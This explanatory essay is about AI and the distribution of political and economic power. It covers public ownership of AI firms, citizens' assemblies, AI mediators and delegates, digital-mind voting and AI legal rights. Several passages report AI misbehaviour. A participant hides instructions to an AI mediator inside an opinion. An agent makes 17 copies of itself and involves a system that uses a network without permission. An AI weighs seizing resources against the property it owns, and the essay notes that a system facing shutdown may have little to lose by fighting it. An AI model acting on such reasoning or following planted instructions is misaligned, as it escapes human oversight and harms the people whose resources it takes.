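| Trump administration's stakes | The Treasury | Nobody, according to Hassett | The government, by selling |
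| Alaska's fund | Residents and the state budget | The fund's managers | Voters, for the principal; politicians, for the dividend |
| Norway's fund | The national budget | Managers at the central bank | Parliament |
| Global capital tax | People in the countries that join | The new owners, if they receive shares | Any country large enough to leave |
| Windfall clause | Whoever the contract names | Existing shareholders | A company that can ignore the courts |
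| Open Global Investment | Shareholders | Shareholders, in proportion to their money | The company's home government |
| Basic capital | Every account holder | Account holders or their fund managers | Account holders, by selling; the legislature, by taxing |

### When the government owns what it regulates

A government that profits from AI companies may regulate them too gently. Suppose a new model would earn its developer $10 billion and do $4 billion of harm to people who don't use it. Private owners would release it, while a government that cared only about the harm would block it. If the public owned half the company, the public would gain $5 billion and lose $4 billion, so a government acting for the public would allow the release. If the harm were $8 billion, private owners would still release the model, but a government acting for the public would block it.

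Public ownership could therefore make the company more careful but the regulator less careful. Lax regulation is more likely if the profits go into officials' own budget while the harm falls on people elsewhere. Voters might also want weaker regulation. If a safety rule reduced the value of Sanders's fund by 2 percent, each American's payment would fall by about $21 a year, and the companies would publicize the loss.

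Signs of this conflict have already appeared. Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from chip sales to China in return for export licences, so the government now earns money from sales it once restricted for security reasons. CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* points out that such a deal can profit the government much as shares would. In November 2025, Norway's parliament suspended the ethical rules on selling shares held by the country's wealth fund, after the finance minister warned that they might force the fund to sell its stakes in companies such as Amazon and Microsoft.

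Kimball (2026) argues in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that a government with so much at stake would make sure AI companies never failed. Sanders's bill forbids using the fund's money for bailouts, but Congress could rescue a company with other money, and millions of people waiting for their dividend would want it to. Intel's investors already have the opposite worry, that government support could end. One told Fortune (2026) that his firm had stopped buying more Intel shares because he did not know what would happen if that support ended.

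A government might also use its votes to strengthen itself. If the US government had controlled half of Anthropic's votes and board seats during the company's dispute with the Pentagon, it might have replaced the managers who refused its demands. Sanders's independent commission, with its experts in privacy and AI safety, is a serious attempt to prevent this, but its success depends on how independent the commissioners would be in practice.

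Separating ownership from regulation would help. The fund could hold non-voting shares or, like Norway's, small stakes in many industries. But such a fund would have little power over what AI companies do, and gaining that power was one of Sanders's main reasons for proposing his.

### Income without a say

Income brings people some political power. If one in ten Americans, about 34 million people, gave 1 percent of a $1,030 dividend to a campaign, they would raise about $350 million, nearly as much as the opponents of California's billionaire tax spent. But a few billionaires could raise the same amount with a few phone calls, while 34 million people would have to agree on a cause and each give about $10.

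Recipients also have nothing to withhold, because refusing a dividend hurts only themselves. This is the shift of leverage to the state that Kulveit and colleagues warn about. Alaskans could vote and the state still needed their work, but they could not stop politicians from cutting the dividend. People who could not vote and whose work was not needed would be in a much weaker position.

Shares with votes would be better, but only if managers obeyed the results or courts and police could force them to. Public ownership therefore cannot replace political control of the people and machines that enforce the law.

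Trammell and Patel doubt that people must be useful to have power. They suggest that the ability to destroy things may also give people a claim to be heard. They also draw a comparison with exercise. When jobs stopped keeping people fit, people started going to the gym, and a society could similarly find deliberate ways to keep power spread after work no longer did so. But people who had already lost their leverage would need the consent of those who had gained it before power could be spread again, whereas anyone can join a gym without permission.

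## Can new ways of deciding together resist the influence of wealth?

A dividend gives people money but no say in decisions, so some reformers would rather change how a society makes them. Wealth can influence who decides, what they hear, how their views are counted, and what officials do with the result. New designs usually block only one of these kinds of influence.

### Choosing lawmakers by lot

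Sortition means choosing decision-makers by lot from the whole population, much as courts choose jurors. Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, wants citizens chosen this way to replace professional lawmakers. Leiden University's *Politics Without Politicians* (2026) reports her argument that elections sustain an oligarchic system. In an interview with Claudia Chwalisz, also titled *Politics Without Politicians*, Landemore said that the wealthy, the educated, the well connected and people who like ruling now hold power.

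The philosopher Alexander Guerrero argues that elections discipline politicians only if voters can tell what the politicians are doing. On most subjects they can't, so the companies that do pay attention can capture the people in office. Guerrero would replace the elected legislature with many assemblies, each responsible for one subject, such as farming. Each assembly would have 300 members chosen by lot, who would serve for three years and hear from experts before making law.

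Under sortition, which selects lawmakers by lottery, there are no campaigns to fund, and nobody can cultivate future lawmakers before the draw. In an assembly of 99, about one member would come from the richest 1 percent. But after the draw, wealthy interests would have only a few people to influence. The $378 million that opponents spent against California's billionaire tax would be about $7.6 million for each of the 50 members needed for a majority. Although bribery is illegal, it may be legal to give a member a well-paid job two years later.

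Small assemblies can also fail to reflect public opinion by chance. If 45 percent of people favour a law, a majority of 99 randomly chosen members will favour it about one time in six. With 300 members, that falls to about one time in 25. Many people also decline the invitation. The organisers of an assembly in Connecticut sent 240,000 letters. Organisers can balance the people who accept by age or income, but not by traits they haven't measured.

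Whoever picks the experts and the agenda may have more influence than anyone offering money. Landemore helped govern a French assembly on end-of-life care, and a former member later wrote that citizens had so little control over the proceedings that they let the facilitators write the report. In Connecticut, Landemore and the other organisers planned to give up all their votes in July 2026 and let the members choose their own experts and timetable.

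### Citizens' assemblies in Ireland and France

Ireland's constitution used to rule out most abortions by protecting the life of the unborn. A citizens' assembly of 99 people chosen by lot spent five weekends on the question. Carnegie UK's *Citizens' Assembly of Ireland* (2026) recounts that they questioned doctors, lawyers and people with personal experience, then recommended changing the constitution. The assembly could only advise, but a parliamentary committee considered its report and backed a referendum, which passed in May 2018 by 66.4 to 33.6 percent, according to the Council of Europe.

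Ireland's citizens' assembly on abortion is good evidence that ordinary people can handle a hard question and that officials sometimes listen. But it is only weak evidence that such assemblies can resist the influence of wealth, because Winters finds that the very rich have no common position on subjects such as abortion.

France's climate convention threatened business interests much more directly. President Emmanuel Macron set it up in 2019 after the "yellow vest" protests, which had begun partly over fuel taxes. Its 150 members made 149 proposals, and Macron promised to send all but three to parliament "without filters".

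Verheecke and Petitjean (2021) report in *Who's after the French "Citizens' Climate Convention"?* that airlines, carmakers, advertisers and makers of farm chemicals all lobbied against the convention's proposals. They write for a group that campaigns against corporate power, but they give specific examples. Air France hired a lobbying firm. An unpublished government study estimated that a green tax on air fares would cost €3 billion and eliminate 70,000 jobs, and the industry repeated those figures widely. The eventual bill dropped some proposals and made others voluntary.

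Macron diluted the convention's recommendations, though people often say he ignored them. Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025), in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate*, found that the government had carried out 20 percent of the recommendations as written and another 51 percent in modified form. The government preferred incentives to regulation, as companies usually do. This fits the account of lobbying, though the government may have had its own reasons.

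The members could have asked for a referendum, which might have got more of their proposals past the lobbyists. They chose not to because they expected to lose, but Landemore says polls found majority support for 13 of their 14 main proposals.

### Polis and vTaiwan

Assemblies are slow and include few people. Polis, an online tool, lets thousands take part by writing short statements and voting on one another's. Software then groups people who vote alike and looks for statements that every group supports. Leaving out a small statistical correction, Polis scores a statement by multiplying together the share of each group that agrees with it:

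score = a₁ × a₂ × … × aₖ

Suppose one group has 900 people and another has 100. If 95 percent of the large group and 10 percent of the small group support a statement, it has 86.5 percent support overall, but its score is only 0.095 (0.95 × 0.10). A statement that 70 percent of each group supports scores 0.49 and ranks higher. This scoring method rewards people for writing statements that their opponents can accept.

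It also gives a small group something close to a veto, which a rich actor could buy. Say 900 of 1,000 participants support a tax on data centres. A company would need 800 fake accounts to deny them a majority, but it might need only 100 that voted alike to ruin the score, because the software could treat those accounts as a separate group. Identity checks would stop fake accounts, but the company could still pay real people to take part.

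The best-known use of Polis is vTaiwan, a process that volunteer programmers built with a government minister after students occupied Taiwan's legislature in 2014. In 2015 vTaiwan took up the regulation of Uber. Supporters and opponents of the company agreed on matters such as passenger insurance, and the government drew on these points in new rules. Uber did not get the rules it wanted, despite its money. By 2018 vTaiwan had dealt with 26 issues, and its organisers said that about 80 percent had led to government action.

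That success rate partly reflects which issues ministries were willing to bring. vTaiwan worked best on new online businesses, where officials needed rules and had not yet taken sides. No law obliged them to use it or to follow the result, and its use declined after 2018. Officials do have to respond to any petition that gets 5,000 signatures on Join, Taiwan's official petition site, but they can refuse what it asks for.

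### AI mediators

Polis can sort votes, but it can take only limited account of the reasons people give. Researchers at Google DeepMind built an AI mediator that works with written arguments and named it the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher of public debate. As *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains, each member of a small group first writes an opinion. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses these predictions to run a simulated election and shows the group the winners. The members then vote, criticise the favourite and receive revised versions.

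The original experiment, reported in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. Discussions with the AI mediator also reduced disagreement, while unmediated discussions did not. However, the groups had at most five members, and no participant had a large amount of money at stake in the result.

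Whoever runs such a system has to choose how to combine people's preferences. Suppose four people rate one statement 9 out of 10 and a fifth rates it 2, while all five rate another statement 6. A rule that maximises the average picks the first statement, and a rule that protects the least satisfied person picks the second. Both rules are defensible, so an organiser could pick whichever one suited a sponsor.

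Larger groups create another opening for influence. Tessler and colleagues suggest seating 1,000 people at 100 tables of ten, combining the tables' statements in clusters of ten, and then combining the results from the ten clusters. If six votes out of ten decided the outcome at each level, 216 people at the right tables (6 × 6 × 6) could outvote the other 784. The danger is smaller with the Habermas Machine, because it looks for common ground rather than simply following the majority, but organisers should still assign seats at random.

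A participant can also attack the software by hiding instructions to the AI inside what looks like an opinion. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) studied such submissions and found that their effect depends on the balance of views in the group and on the rhetoric. Anyone can try this, but a company can pay specialists to test thousands of versions.

AI mediation may also change who takes part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a discussion if AI helped to run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. If a consultation about AI companies used an AI mediator, many of the companies' critics might therefore stay away.

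### AI delegates and unequal representation

When an AI system mediates a discussion, people still have to write, read and vote, but an AI delegate would do this for them. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where an AI agent interviews its user and then joins discussions while the user is away. The site had hosted 140 discussions with 159 agents when the paper was written.

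Opinions that agents wrote on their own had an average similarity of 0.745, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same phrase. Low and colleagues suspect that the opinions reflected the underlying model's own leanings. If so, a company whose model ran millions of delegates could shift a public debate without persuading any citizens.

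AI delegates can capture some of people's political preferences. Gudiño-Rosero trained models on Brazilians' choices among 67 policies from the 2022 presidential election. The models predicted people's other choices better than a rule that assumed each person always agreed with the candidate from their political side.

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, had 746 Americans help set an AI safety budget in three ways. On a ten-point scale, participants rated joining the discussion themselves 7.6, sending a delegate 6.9, and telling a single AI system what they wanted 6.1. The other members of each discussion were AI agents, so the experiment did not compare delegates with a meeting of real people.

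Anthis and colleagues also ran 5,947 discussions among agents that represented simulated people, and measured how close the group's budget came to what each person wanted:

S = 100 − ½(|p₁ − g₁| + |p₂ − g₂| + |p₃ − g₃| + |p₄ − g₄|)

Here p is the percentage the person wanted for each of four priorities, and g is the percentage the group gave it. Someone who wanted 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent and got 25 percent for each would score 80.

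People did better if their agents wrote longer messages, cooperated less or asked for specific numbers. Exaggerating those numbers helped less than stating them honestly. Of the five models tested, Claude Opus 5 gained the most influence and Mistral Large the least. If better models cost more, richer citizens could buy some of that advantage.

People might never find out that their delegates are worse than others'. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees. On average, a stronger model sold the same item for $3.64 more than a weaker one did, and the median price was $12. The stronger model sold a broken bicycle for $65, while the weaker one sold it for $38. Yet people rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair. These were small trades among colleagues, but a voter would have even less chance of noticing a poor delegate,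 because political decisions have no prices to compare.

The number of agents matters as well as their quality. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) warns that wealthy groups could overwhelm public consultations with large numbers of them. If 10,000 citizens each send one delegate to a consultation and a company sends 90,000, the company writes nine-tenths of the submissions. In an election, the company's extra delegates would bring it no extra votes. It is therefore easier to keep influence equal when delegates vote than when they lobby, provided that each voting delegate belongs to a verified citizen.

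Sharp and colleagues also think cheap agents could help people who can't now afford lawyers or lobbyists. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses giving everyone a basic agent, or matching agents only with others of similar ability, but warns that a solution won't come easily. Landemore favours experiments with delegates, but she thinks people who handed the whole task to AI would lose the ability to understand the decisions and end up deferring to it blindly.

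### Public input into AI companies' rules

AI companies have used some of these methods to set rules for their own models. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans used Polis to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, contributing 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. Anthropic then trained one model on the public's rules and another on its own rules. The model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics.

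The experiment showed that a company can train a model on rules the public helped write. But it gave the public very little power, because Anthropic decided which statements to remove, how to turn the rest into principles and whether to use the result. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, about respecting the rights of disabled people, to the rules for its commercial models. In 2025 OpenAI compared the views of about 1,000 people from several countries with its published rules for how its models should behave, and changed some of the rules. Anthis and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, write that policy specialists still develop much AI safety policy among themselves, with help from AI agents.

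A rich actor has little need to manipulate this kind of consultation, since the company's owners and managers already control it. Lazar and Pascal also want a well-funded public developer that works only in the public interest. That would give citizens an alternative to the companies only if elected officials kept control of the developer and funded it well enough to keep up with them.

### Quadratic voting

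An ordinary vote counts someone who barely cares as much as someone whose livelihood is at stake. Quadratic voting lets people show how much they care, but makes each extra vote on a question more expensive:

cost = n²

With 100 credits, a person can cast 10 votes on one question, or 5 votes on each of four. Suppose 30 people mildly favour a road and spend 4 credits each for 2 votes, while 10 people who would lose their homes spend 81 credits each for 9 votes. The supporters have 60 votes and the opponents have 90, so the road fails. Under one person, one vote, it would have passed by 30 to 10.

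Citizens have equal voting power if everyone gets the same number of credits and nobody can buy more. The economist Glen Weyl and the mathematician Steven Lalley originally proposed that people pay with money and that the proceeds be shared equally among everyone. Charging the square of the number of votes would reduce the advantage of the rich but not remove it. If each credit cost a dollar, someone with $100 could buy 10 votes and someone with $1 million could buy 1,000, which is 100 times the votes for 10,000 times the money.

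Even that limit fails if the rich person can use other people's names. The millionaire would get 100,000 votes instead of 1,000 by giving $100 each to 10,000 people who vote as instructed. Equal credits do not fully solve this, because people who care little about a question might sell their credits. A secret ballot helps, since the buyer can't check how anyone voted.

The best-known test in politics avoided most of these dangers because the voters knew one another. In 2019, Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives each received 100 credits to rank 107 bills that needed funding. An equal-pay bill came first with 60 votes. The ranking guided the budget but was not binding, and party leaders chose the bills on the list.

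### Bargaining over data

AI companies still need fresh information that ordinary people produce. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) propose that writers, researchers and other groups pool their data and appoint trusted organisations to negotiate over it. Those organisations could demand payment, limits on how companies use the data, or reports on that use.

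One person's data adds almost no value to a large model, so people can bargain over their data only in large numbers. Suppose a company would lose nothing if one writer withdrew their work, but $1 billion a year if a million writers did. The million writers could ask for up to $1,000 a year each if they bargained together, though none of them could demand anything alone.

Vincent and colleagues report no trial of their proposal. Canada's news business offers a rough precedent. After a 2023 law required large platforms to bargain with publishers over links to news, Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, but Meta blocked news on its platforms in Canada, so the publishers had leverage only over the company that wanted to keep linking to their news.

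AI companies could often respond as Meta did. They can keep using data they have already copied, and new data matters less now that models improve largely through practice problems. They could also divide the sellers by signing generous deals with a few large publishers and leaving everyone else with little to offer. Competition law is another obstacle, because sellers who agree on terms can look like a cartel. Vincent and colleagues want regulators to explicitly allow this kind of bargaining, though they acknowledge that it could produce "labor cartels".

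A signed contract binds the company, unlike a consultation. But people's leverage to get one, like that of strikers, depends on the company needing what they provide. That leverage would shrink if AI systems came to produce most of the data used to train newer systems.

### Who would give up the last word

Most of these trials left the final decision with people who already had power. The clearest exception is Michigan's redistricting commission, which draws the state's electoral maps. Its 13 members are ordinary voters chosen largely by lot from applicants: four Republicans, four Democrats and five independents.

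| Trial | Who had the last word |
|---|---|
| Irish assembly on abortion | Voters, once parliament had agreed to a referendum |
| French climate convention | The president and parliament |
| vTaiwan | Ministries and the legislature |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Anthropic |
| Colorado's quadratic vote | The legislature |
| Michigan's redistricting commission | Its 13 members, subject to the courts |

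Landemore thinks that purely advisory assemblies are "prone to capture" and can give people the illusion of power. Binding assemblies' decisions would be harder to water down afterwards, but wealthy interests would spend more trying to influence them beforehand, because ministers couldn't ignore the result.

Officials have reasons to keep assemblies weak. When a member of the French end-of-life assembly asked why it had less power than the climate convention, the president of the National Assembly replied that its members had "no legitimacy to decide". Her objection has some merit, because voters didn't elect the members and can't remove them. A referendum on the assembly's proposals would answer much of this objection, but it would bring back the expensive campaigns that sortition avoids.

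Politicians may still give up a decision they would rather not make. An assembly on abortion let Irish parties put off a question that divided their own members. Taxes on large fortunes are different, because donors would notice if a party let an assembly set them.

Unrest can also force a concession, but the French case fits Acemoglu and Robinson's warning that promises made under threat may not be kept once the threat fades. Macron made his offer after months of protest. By the time parliament considered the bill in 2021, the protests had faded while lobbying continued.

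In 2018, Michigan's voters bypassed their legislature by amending the state constitution through a ballot measure. This is the most promising route where the law allows it, because the politicians who stood to lose from the change could not veto it. Many countries have no such procedure, and California's vote on billionaires shows how much money opponents may spend.

AI companies could also voluntarily limit their own control. If a citizens' assembly chose the trustees who elect most of Anthropic's board, the public would have an indirect say over the company that no shareholder could outvote. The people who now choose those trustees would first have to agree to give up that power.

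## Who would vote and own when minds can be copied or enhanced?

Assemblies, ballots and quadratic votes all start from a list of citizens. Governments can keep such a list because people are easy to count, take about 18 years to become voters, and are similar enough that nobody has an obvious claim to extra votes. All three conditions could fail for digital minds, meaning software minds that might have interests or moral claims. Someone might create a new adult mind in minutes, run thousands of copies at once, and make some of them think far faster than any person.

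No one has built a mind that a government accepts as a voter, and philosophers disagree about whether software could be conscious. How copies should vote will matter only if someone builds such minds and a state makes them citizens.

### Making voters instead of persuading them

Say a town has 100 voters and one of them makes 99 copies of herself. If every copy can vote, she and her copies have 100 of the 199 votes, which is a majority. In a town of N voters, N − 1 copies are enough.

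If copies can vote, anyone who can pay for copying can buy votes. Californians rejected the billionaire tax by 5.6 percentage points, after opponents spent $378 million. If 12 million people voted, supporters with the same amount of money could have reversed the result without persuading anyone, by making about 672,000 voting copies at $560 each.

The secret ballot discourages ordinary vote-buying, but it would do little to stop people from copying themselves to gain votes. A copy starts out with the original's opinions, so the original can be fairly sure how it will vote, though the copy might change its mind after the election.

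A waiting period would make it more expensive to create a voter by copying a mind. If a mind ran on hardware that rents for $2 an hour, a voter who existed only on election day would cost $48, while one who had to exist for a year first would cost $17,520. But the economist Robin Hanson, in *The Age of Em* (2016), expects the cost of running a mind to be roughly proportional to its speed. A copy running at a thousandth of normal speed could complete the year for less than $18, and would experience it as about nine hours.

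### Minds that outnumber people or gain more than they do

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) argues that existing democratic principles could be enough to ruin people who shared a society with digital minds. Equal votes would let an enormous digital majority control taxes, benefits and property law.

Giving digital minds the same benefits as people would also cause problems. If a state pays 100 people $20,000 a year each, and 9,900 digital minds become eligible, the same budget gives everyone $200. That might be enough to run a digital mind, but not to feed a person. Spending the money wherever it did the most good could leave people with even less. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's examples, the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, providing 120 times as many months of life.

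Digital minds might also gain more well-being each year than humans do, for instance by thinking faster, feeling stronger pleasures or having desires that take few resources to satisfy. Shulman and Bostrom call a mind that is superhumanly good at turning resources into well-being a "super-beneficiary".

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that the original paper conflates one mind that gains more than any person with many minds that outweigh people only as a group. The difference matters in politics because a thousand copies could cast a thousand votes, while a single ecstatic mind might have a strong claim to people's resources but would still have only one vote.

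Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which digital super-beneficiaries get 99.99 percent of all resources and humans get 0.01 percent. If digital minds made the economy a million times larger, the human share would be 100 times today's economy. Humans could be very rich under this arrangement, but they would depend on the majority to keep honouring it.

One way to make the majority reliable would be to design most digital minds to want to protect people's rights. Shulman and Bostrom see an ethical problem in engineering consent, but they point out that programmers have to give a new mind some preferences. The political problem is at least as serious, because whoever chose the preferences of most voters would in effect choose the government. In a later list of tentative claims, *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) conclude that once people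 can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change the principle of one person, one vote or regulate the making of minds.

### Who would lose under each remedy

Shulman and Bostrom test rules for digital minds by asking whether people would accept the same rules for humans with the same abilities. If anyone could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would surely limit births. Limits on copying digital minds therefore need not be mere prejudice against software.

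The table shows how much power the woman with 150 copies would have under different rules:

| Rule | Votes of her group | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| One vote for each mind | 151 of 250 | 60% |
| Votes weighted by speed, with her copies at a tenth of normal speed | 16 of 115 | 14% |
| Her vote split among her copies | 1 of 100 | 1% |
| One copy allowed per person, and everyone makes one | 2 of 200 | 1% |

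Splitting votes would remove the political motive for copying, but each copy would have only 1/151 of a vote, even if it had lived apart from the original for 30 years and now disagreed with her about everything. Someone whose mind was stolen and copied would also lose most of her vote unless the law made an exception. A new mind that a company trained from scratch might get no vote at all, because the company would have none to share with it.

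Limits on copying would let every citizen keep a whole vote, but they would disadvantage people who wanted more copies and employers who wanted more workers. Everyone would lose some privacy, because officials would have to search private computers for illegal copies. Bostrom and Shulman suggest using digital inspectors that report only whether they found a crime and then erase their memory of everything else. That would protect people's secrets, but whoever controlled the inspectors would still have a great deal of power.

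A country would also find it hard to keep strict limits if its rivals had none. Hanson thinks an economy of copied workers might double in size every few weeks. In *Ideas wanted*, an online discussion started by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, one commenter thought copying would be so attractive that most copies would probably end up without votes.

Another remedy is to make anyone who creates a mind give it enough money to live on, so that it could refuse a bad job. At a 5 percent return, a mind that costs $1,000 a year to run would need an endowment of $20,000, so 150 copies would need $3 million. People who could not afford an endowment would lose the chance to have digital children. Billionaires could easily afford to endow many copies, so the rule would have to come with some limit on votes.

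Finally, people and digital minds could elect separate chambers, with every law needing the consent of both. Nobody could then outvote humans by making copies. But in a society of 100 people and 9,900 digital minds, representatives of 51 people could block a law that everyone else wanted, and a rich person would have to win over only those few to block it. Deadlock also tends to benefit whoever already owns the most. Cyprus's 1960 constitution similarly required separate majorities of Greek and Turkish Cypriot members for tax laws. The two sides were deadlocked over taxes within a year or so, and the shared government broke down in 1963.

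### Hanson's society of copied workers

Hanson describes what might happen if hardly anyone limited copying. He imagines that people scan human brains and run the scans as software, called "ems" (short for emulations). An employer could train one em as an accountant and then make a million copies. Once about 1,000 people's scans were competing for jobs, Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to no more than about four times the cost of an em's hardware and utilities.

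Wages would still be a larger share of world income than they are now, because there would be so many workers. This is the reverse of the case in which machines replace labour easily and workers grow richer while their share of income shrinks. A typical em would spend at least a quarter of its pay on hardware and utilities, so the owners of those would receive much of the income counted as wages.

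Employers would rarely need any particular em, since they could replace a striker with a copy of someone more willing to work. Ems might do better by bargaining in clans, each made up of all the copies of one person. Hanson expects the 1,000 most productive clans to earn most of the wages, but if they earned equal amounts, a strike by one clan would affect only about a thousandth of the work.

Ems might not want to strike anyway. A critique of Hanson's book at Econlib (2016) argues that employers would mostly copy humble workaholics who were happy to serve them. If those copies could vote, employers would be filling the electorate with people they selected for obedience. Bostrom and Shulman similarly fear that one unusually compliant mind could copy itself into a vast exploited underclass.

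Hanson thinks that one vote per em would work badly and that shifting coalitions of clans might dominate politics. Weighting votes by speed would stop anyone from gaining power by running many slow copies, and he considers it feasible, though it would require intrusive monitoring. But if the cost of a mind rises in proportion to its speed, these votes are also weighted by spending on hardware, which is close to plutocracy by law.

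Hanson expects strong central rulers to be more feasible among ems, partly because an em ruler could think faster than his subjects and give sensitive jobs to copies of himself. Generals copied from the ruler would share his memories and most of his aims, at least at first, so he would have less reason than a human dictator to worry about their loyalty.

Hanson's forecast depends on his assumption that brain emulation would arrive while other kinds of AI were less than halfway to human ability. Ordinary AI systems now do a lot of skilled work, but nobody has emulated a human brain. If ordinary AI can do every job before anyone emulates a brain, employers will have little use for copied workers, and no clan will get rich from wages. The problem of copied voters would remain, because it depends only on who can vote.

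### Enhanced people

Drugs, implants or genetic changes might one day raise some people's abilities far beyond the usual human range. Enhanced people could still be counted, but they might no longer be roughly like everyone else.

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that equal rights rest on a human nature that everyone shares, however much people differ in talent or wealth. He warned that people who changed that nature in themselves or their children might claim more rights than people who didn't. He wanted governments to strictly regulate technology that could make such changes.

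James Hughes, a sociologist, took nearly the opposite view in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004). He thinks that rights should belong to persons, whether or not they are human, and that democracies should make safe enhancements available to everyone. A ban might leave enhancement to people rich enough to get it abroad.

Public provision of enhancements would keep people roughly equal only if it kept up with the market. If the public gets each improvement five years after the rich, and improvements raise ability by 3 percent a year, the rich stay about 16 percent ahead. At 30 percent a year, the same delay leaves them 3.7 times as capable as everyone else.

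The philosopher Allen Buchanan argues that even a gap that wide would not make ordinary people worth less. In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), he says that moral status depends on passing a threshold, such as being able to give and respond to reasons. Everyone above it has the same status, just as a genius today has no more than anyone else. The philosopher Shelly Kagan disagrees and thinks status can rise with a being's mental capacities.

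Buchanan's argument protects equal moral status better than it protects equal votes. He allows that a society of enhanced people might demand more competence for some rights, which could leave ordinary adults in the position children are in now. Estlund's idea is that nobody may run the life of another adult who meets a minimum level of competence. This would help ordinary people only if the enhanced could not raise the minimum.

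Enhancement also exposes a weakness in Rawls's standard for political liberty, under which people with equal talent and ambition should have equal prospects of influence. If rich people could buy enhancements to their political talent, they could have far more influence than everyone else without violating the standard as he stated it. Preserving the standard's purpose would require something like the equal access to enhancement that Hughes wants.

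### Owners who never die

Longer lives would make it easier for fortunes to keep compounding and would remove one of the main ways they break up. If a family pays a 40 percent inheritance tax every 30 years and each heir splits what remains between two children, then after 120 years, ignoring growth, 16 heirs share 13 percent of the fortune. Each has less than 1 percent of the original, while an owner who never died would still have all of it. Hanson briefly makes the same point about ems, whose indefinite lifespans could make wealth more unequal.

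An owner who never dies would never owe the heavy inheritance taxes that Trammell and Patel favour. A yearly tax of 1.7 percent on the fortune would take the same share as a 40 percent tax every 30 years. Governments already face this problem with trusts and foundations, which do not die. Britain, for example, charges many trusts up to 6 percent of their assets every ten years.

Copying or enhancing minds could let people keep control, as well as wealth, beyond a normal human lifespan. Today, Musk can control SpaceX's board through his shares, which carry ten votes each, only as long as he lives. Countries that limit presidents to two terms might have to decide whether a copy of a former two-term president could run. Hanson expects minds to become inflexible after a few centuries of experience, which might weaken an old ruler, but an old owner could hire younger managers.

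### Telling one AI from another

Lawyers may have to count AI systems long before anyone considers giving those systems votes. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a person lets Claude speed up a slow home internet connection. Claude makes 17 copies of itself and calls on AI systems from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because one of the systems had been using a defence contractor's network without permission. A court would struggle to decide whether Claude and its copies were one agent or 18, and which system was responsible.

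Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identification, which connects each action to a person who can be held responsible for it, from "thick" identification, which sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals. Thick identification is meant to ensure that a penalty falls on the system that caused the harm and gives it a reason to behave differently.

One proposal is a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. Each of its official actions would need a secure digital certificate traceable to the human owners, which would provide thin identification. Thick identification would develop more gradually. AI systems need money and computing power to pursue almost any goal, so an A-corp's AI managers would have reason to share control only with systems that shared their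 goals, while badly organised A-corps would waste their resources and fail.

This could work for lawsuits, but it would be a poor basis for a list of voters, since anyone with enough money could own many A-corps. The profits would also go to human owners, so A-corps by themselves would not spread wealth. Still, this proposal relies much less on speculative technology than the others, because AI agents that pursue goals already exist and the argument does not require them to be conscious.

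### Whether AI systems should have economic rights

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein went further in an earlier article, *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), arguing that capable AI systems should be able to own property, make contracts and sue. An AI system that people can switch off or retrain at any time may have little to lose by fighting them, but it might prefer to trade with them if it could keep what it earned.

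Suppose an AI system has a 10 percent chance of seizing $100 million, and loses whatever it already owns if it fails. A system that owns nothing has nothing to lose by trying. One that securely owns more than about $11 million would do better not to try, because a 90 percent chance of losing that much outweighs a 10 percent chance of gaining $100 million. If the chance of success rose to 50 percent, the system would have to own more than $100 million before it did better by not trying. Humans would be in much the same position as the elite in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, who have to concede more as revolt becomes more likely to succeed. Humans would also have to convince the AI systems that human courts would protect the systems' property.

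Pope Leo XIV opposes such rights. In an October 2026 address to a meeting on AI, he said that machines are tools, not persons, and that giving them rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility (Leo XIV, 2026, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*). He said that someone harmed by an AI system might have to "confront a faceless entity" (English version in Marcus, 2026, *Report from the Vatican*).

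A-corps would partly meet this concern, because each would have human owners whom a court could identify. But Arbel and colleagues would hold those owners responsible only where they could reasonably have prevented the harm. If a carefully run A-corp with $100,000 did $10 million of damage, its victims might recover only 1 percent of their losses. Governments could reduce this problem by making A-corps buy insurance. Lynn LoPucki, a law professor, has instead argued for banning businesses run by algorithms, saying they would mostly be useful for crime. Some American states, including Idaho and Utah, already rule out legal personhood for AI.

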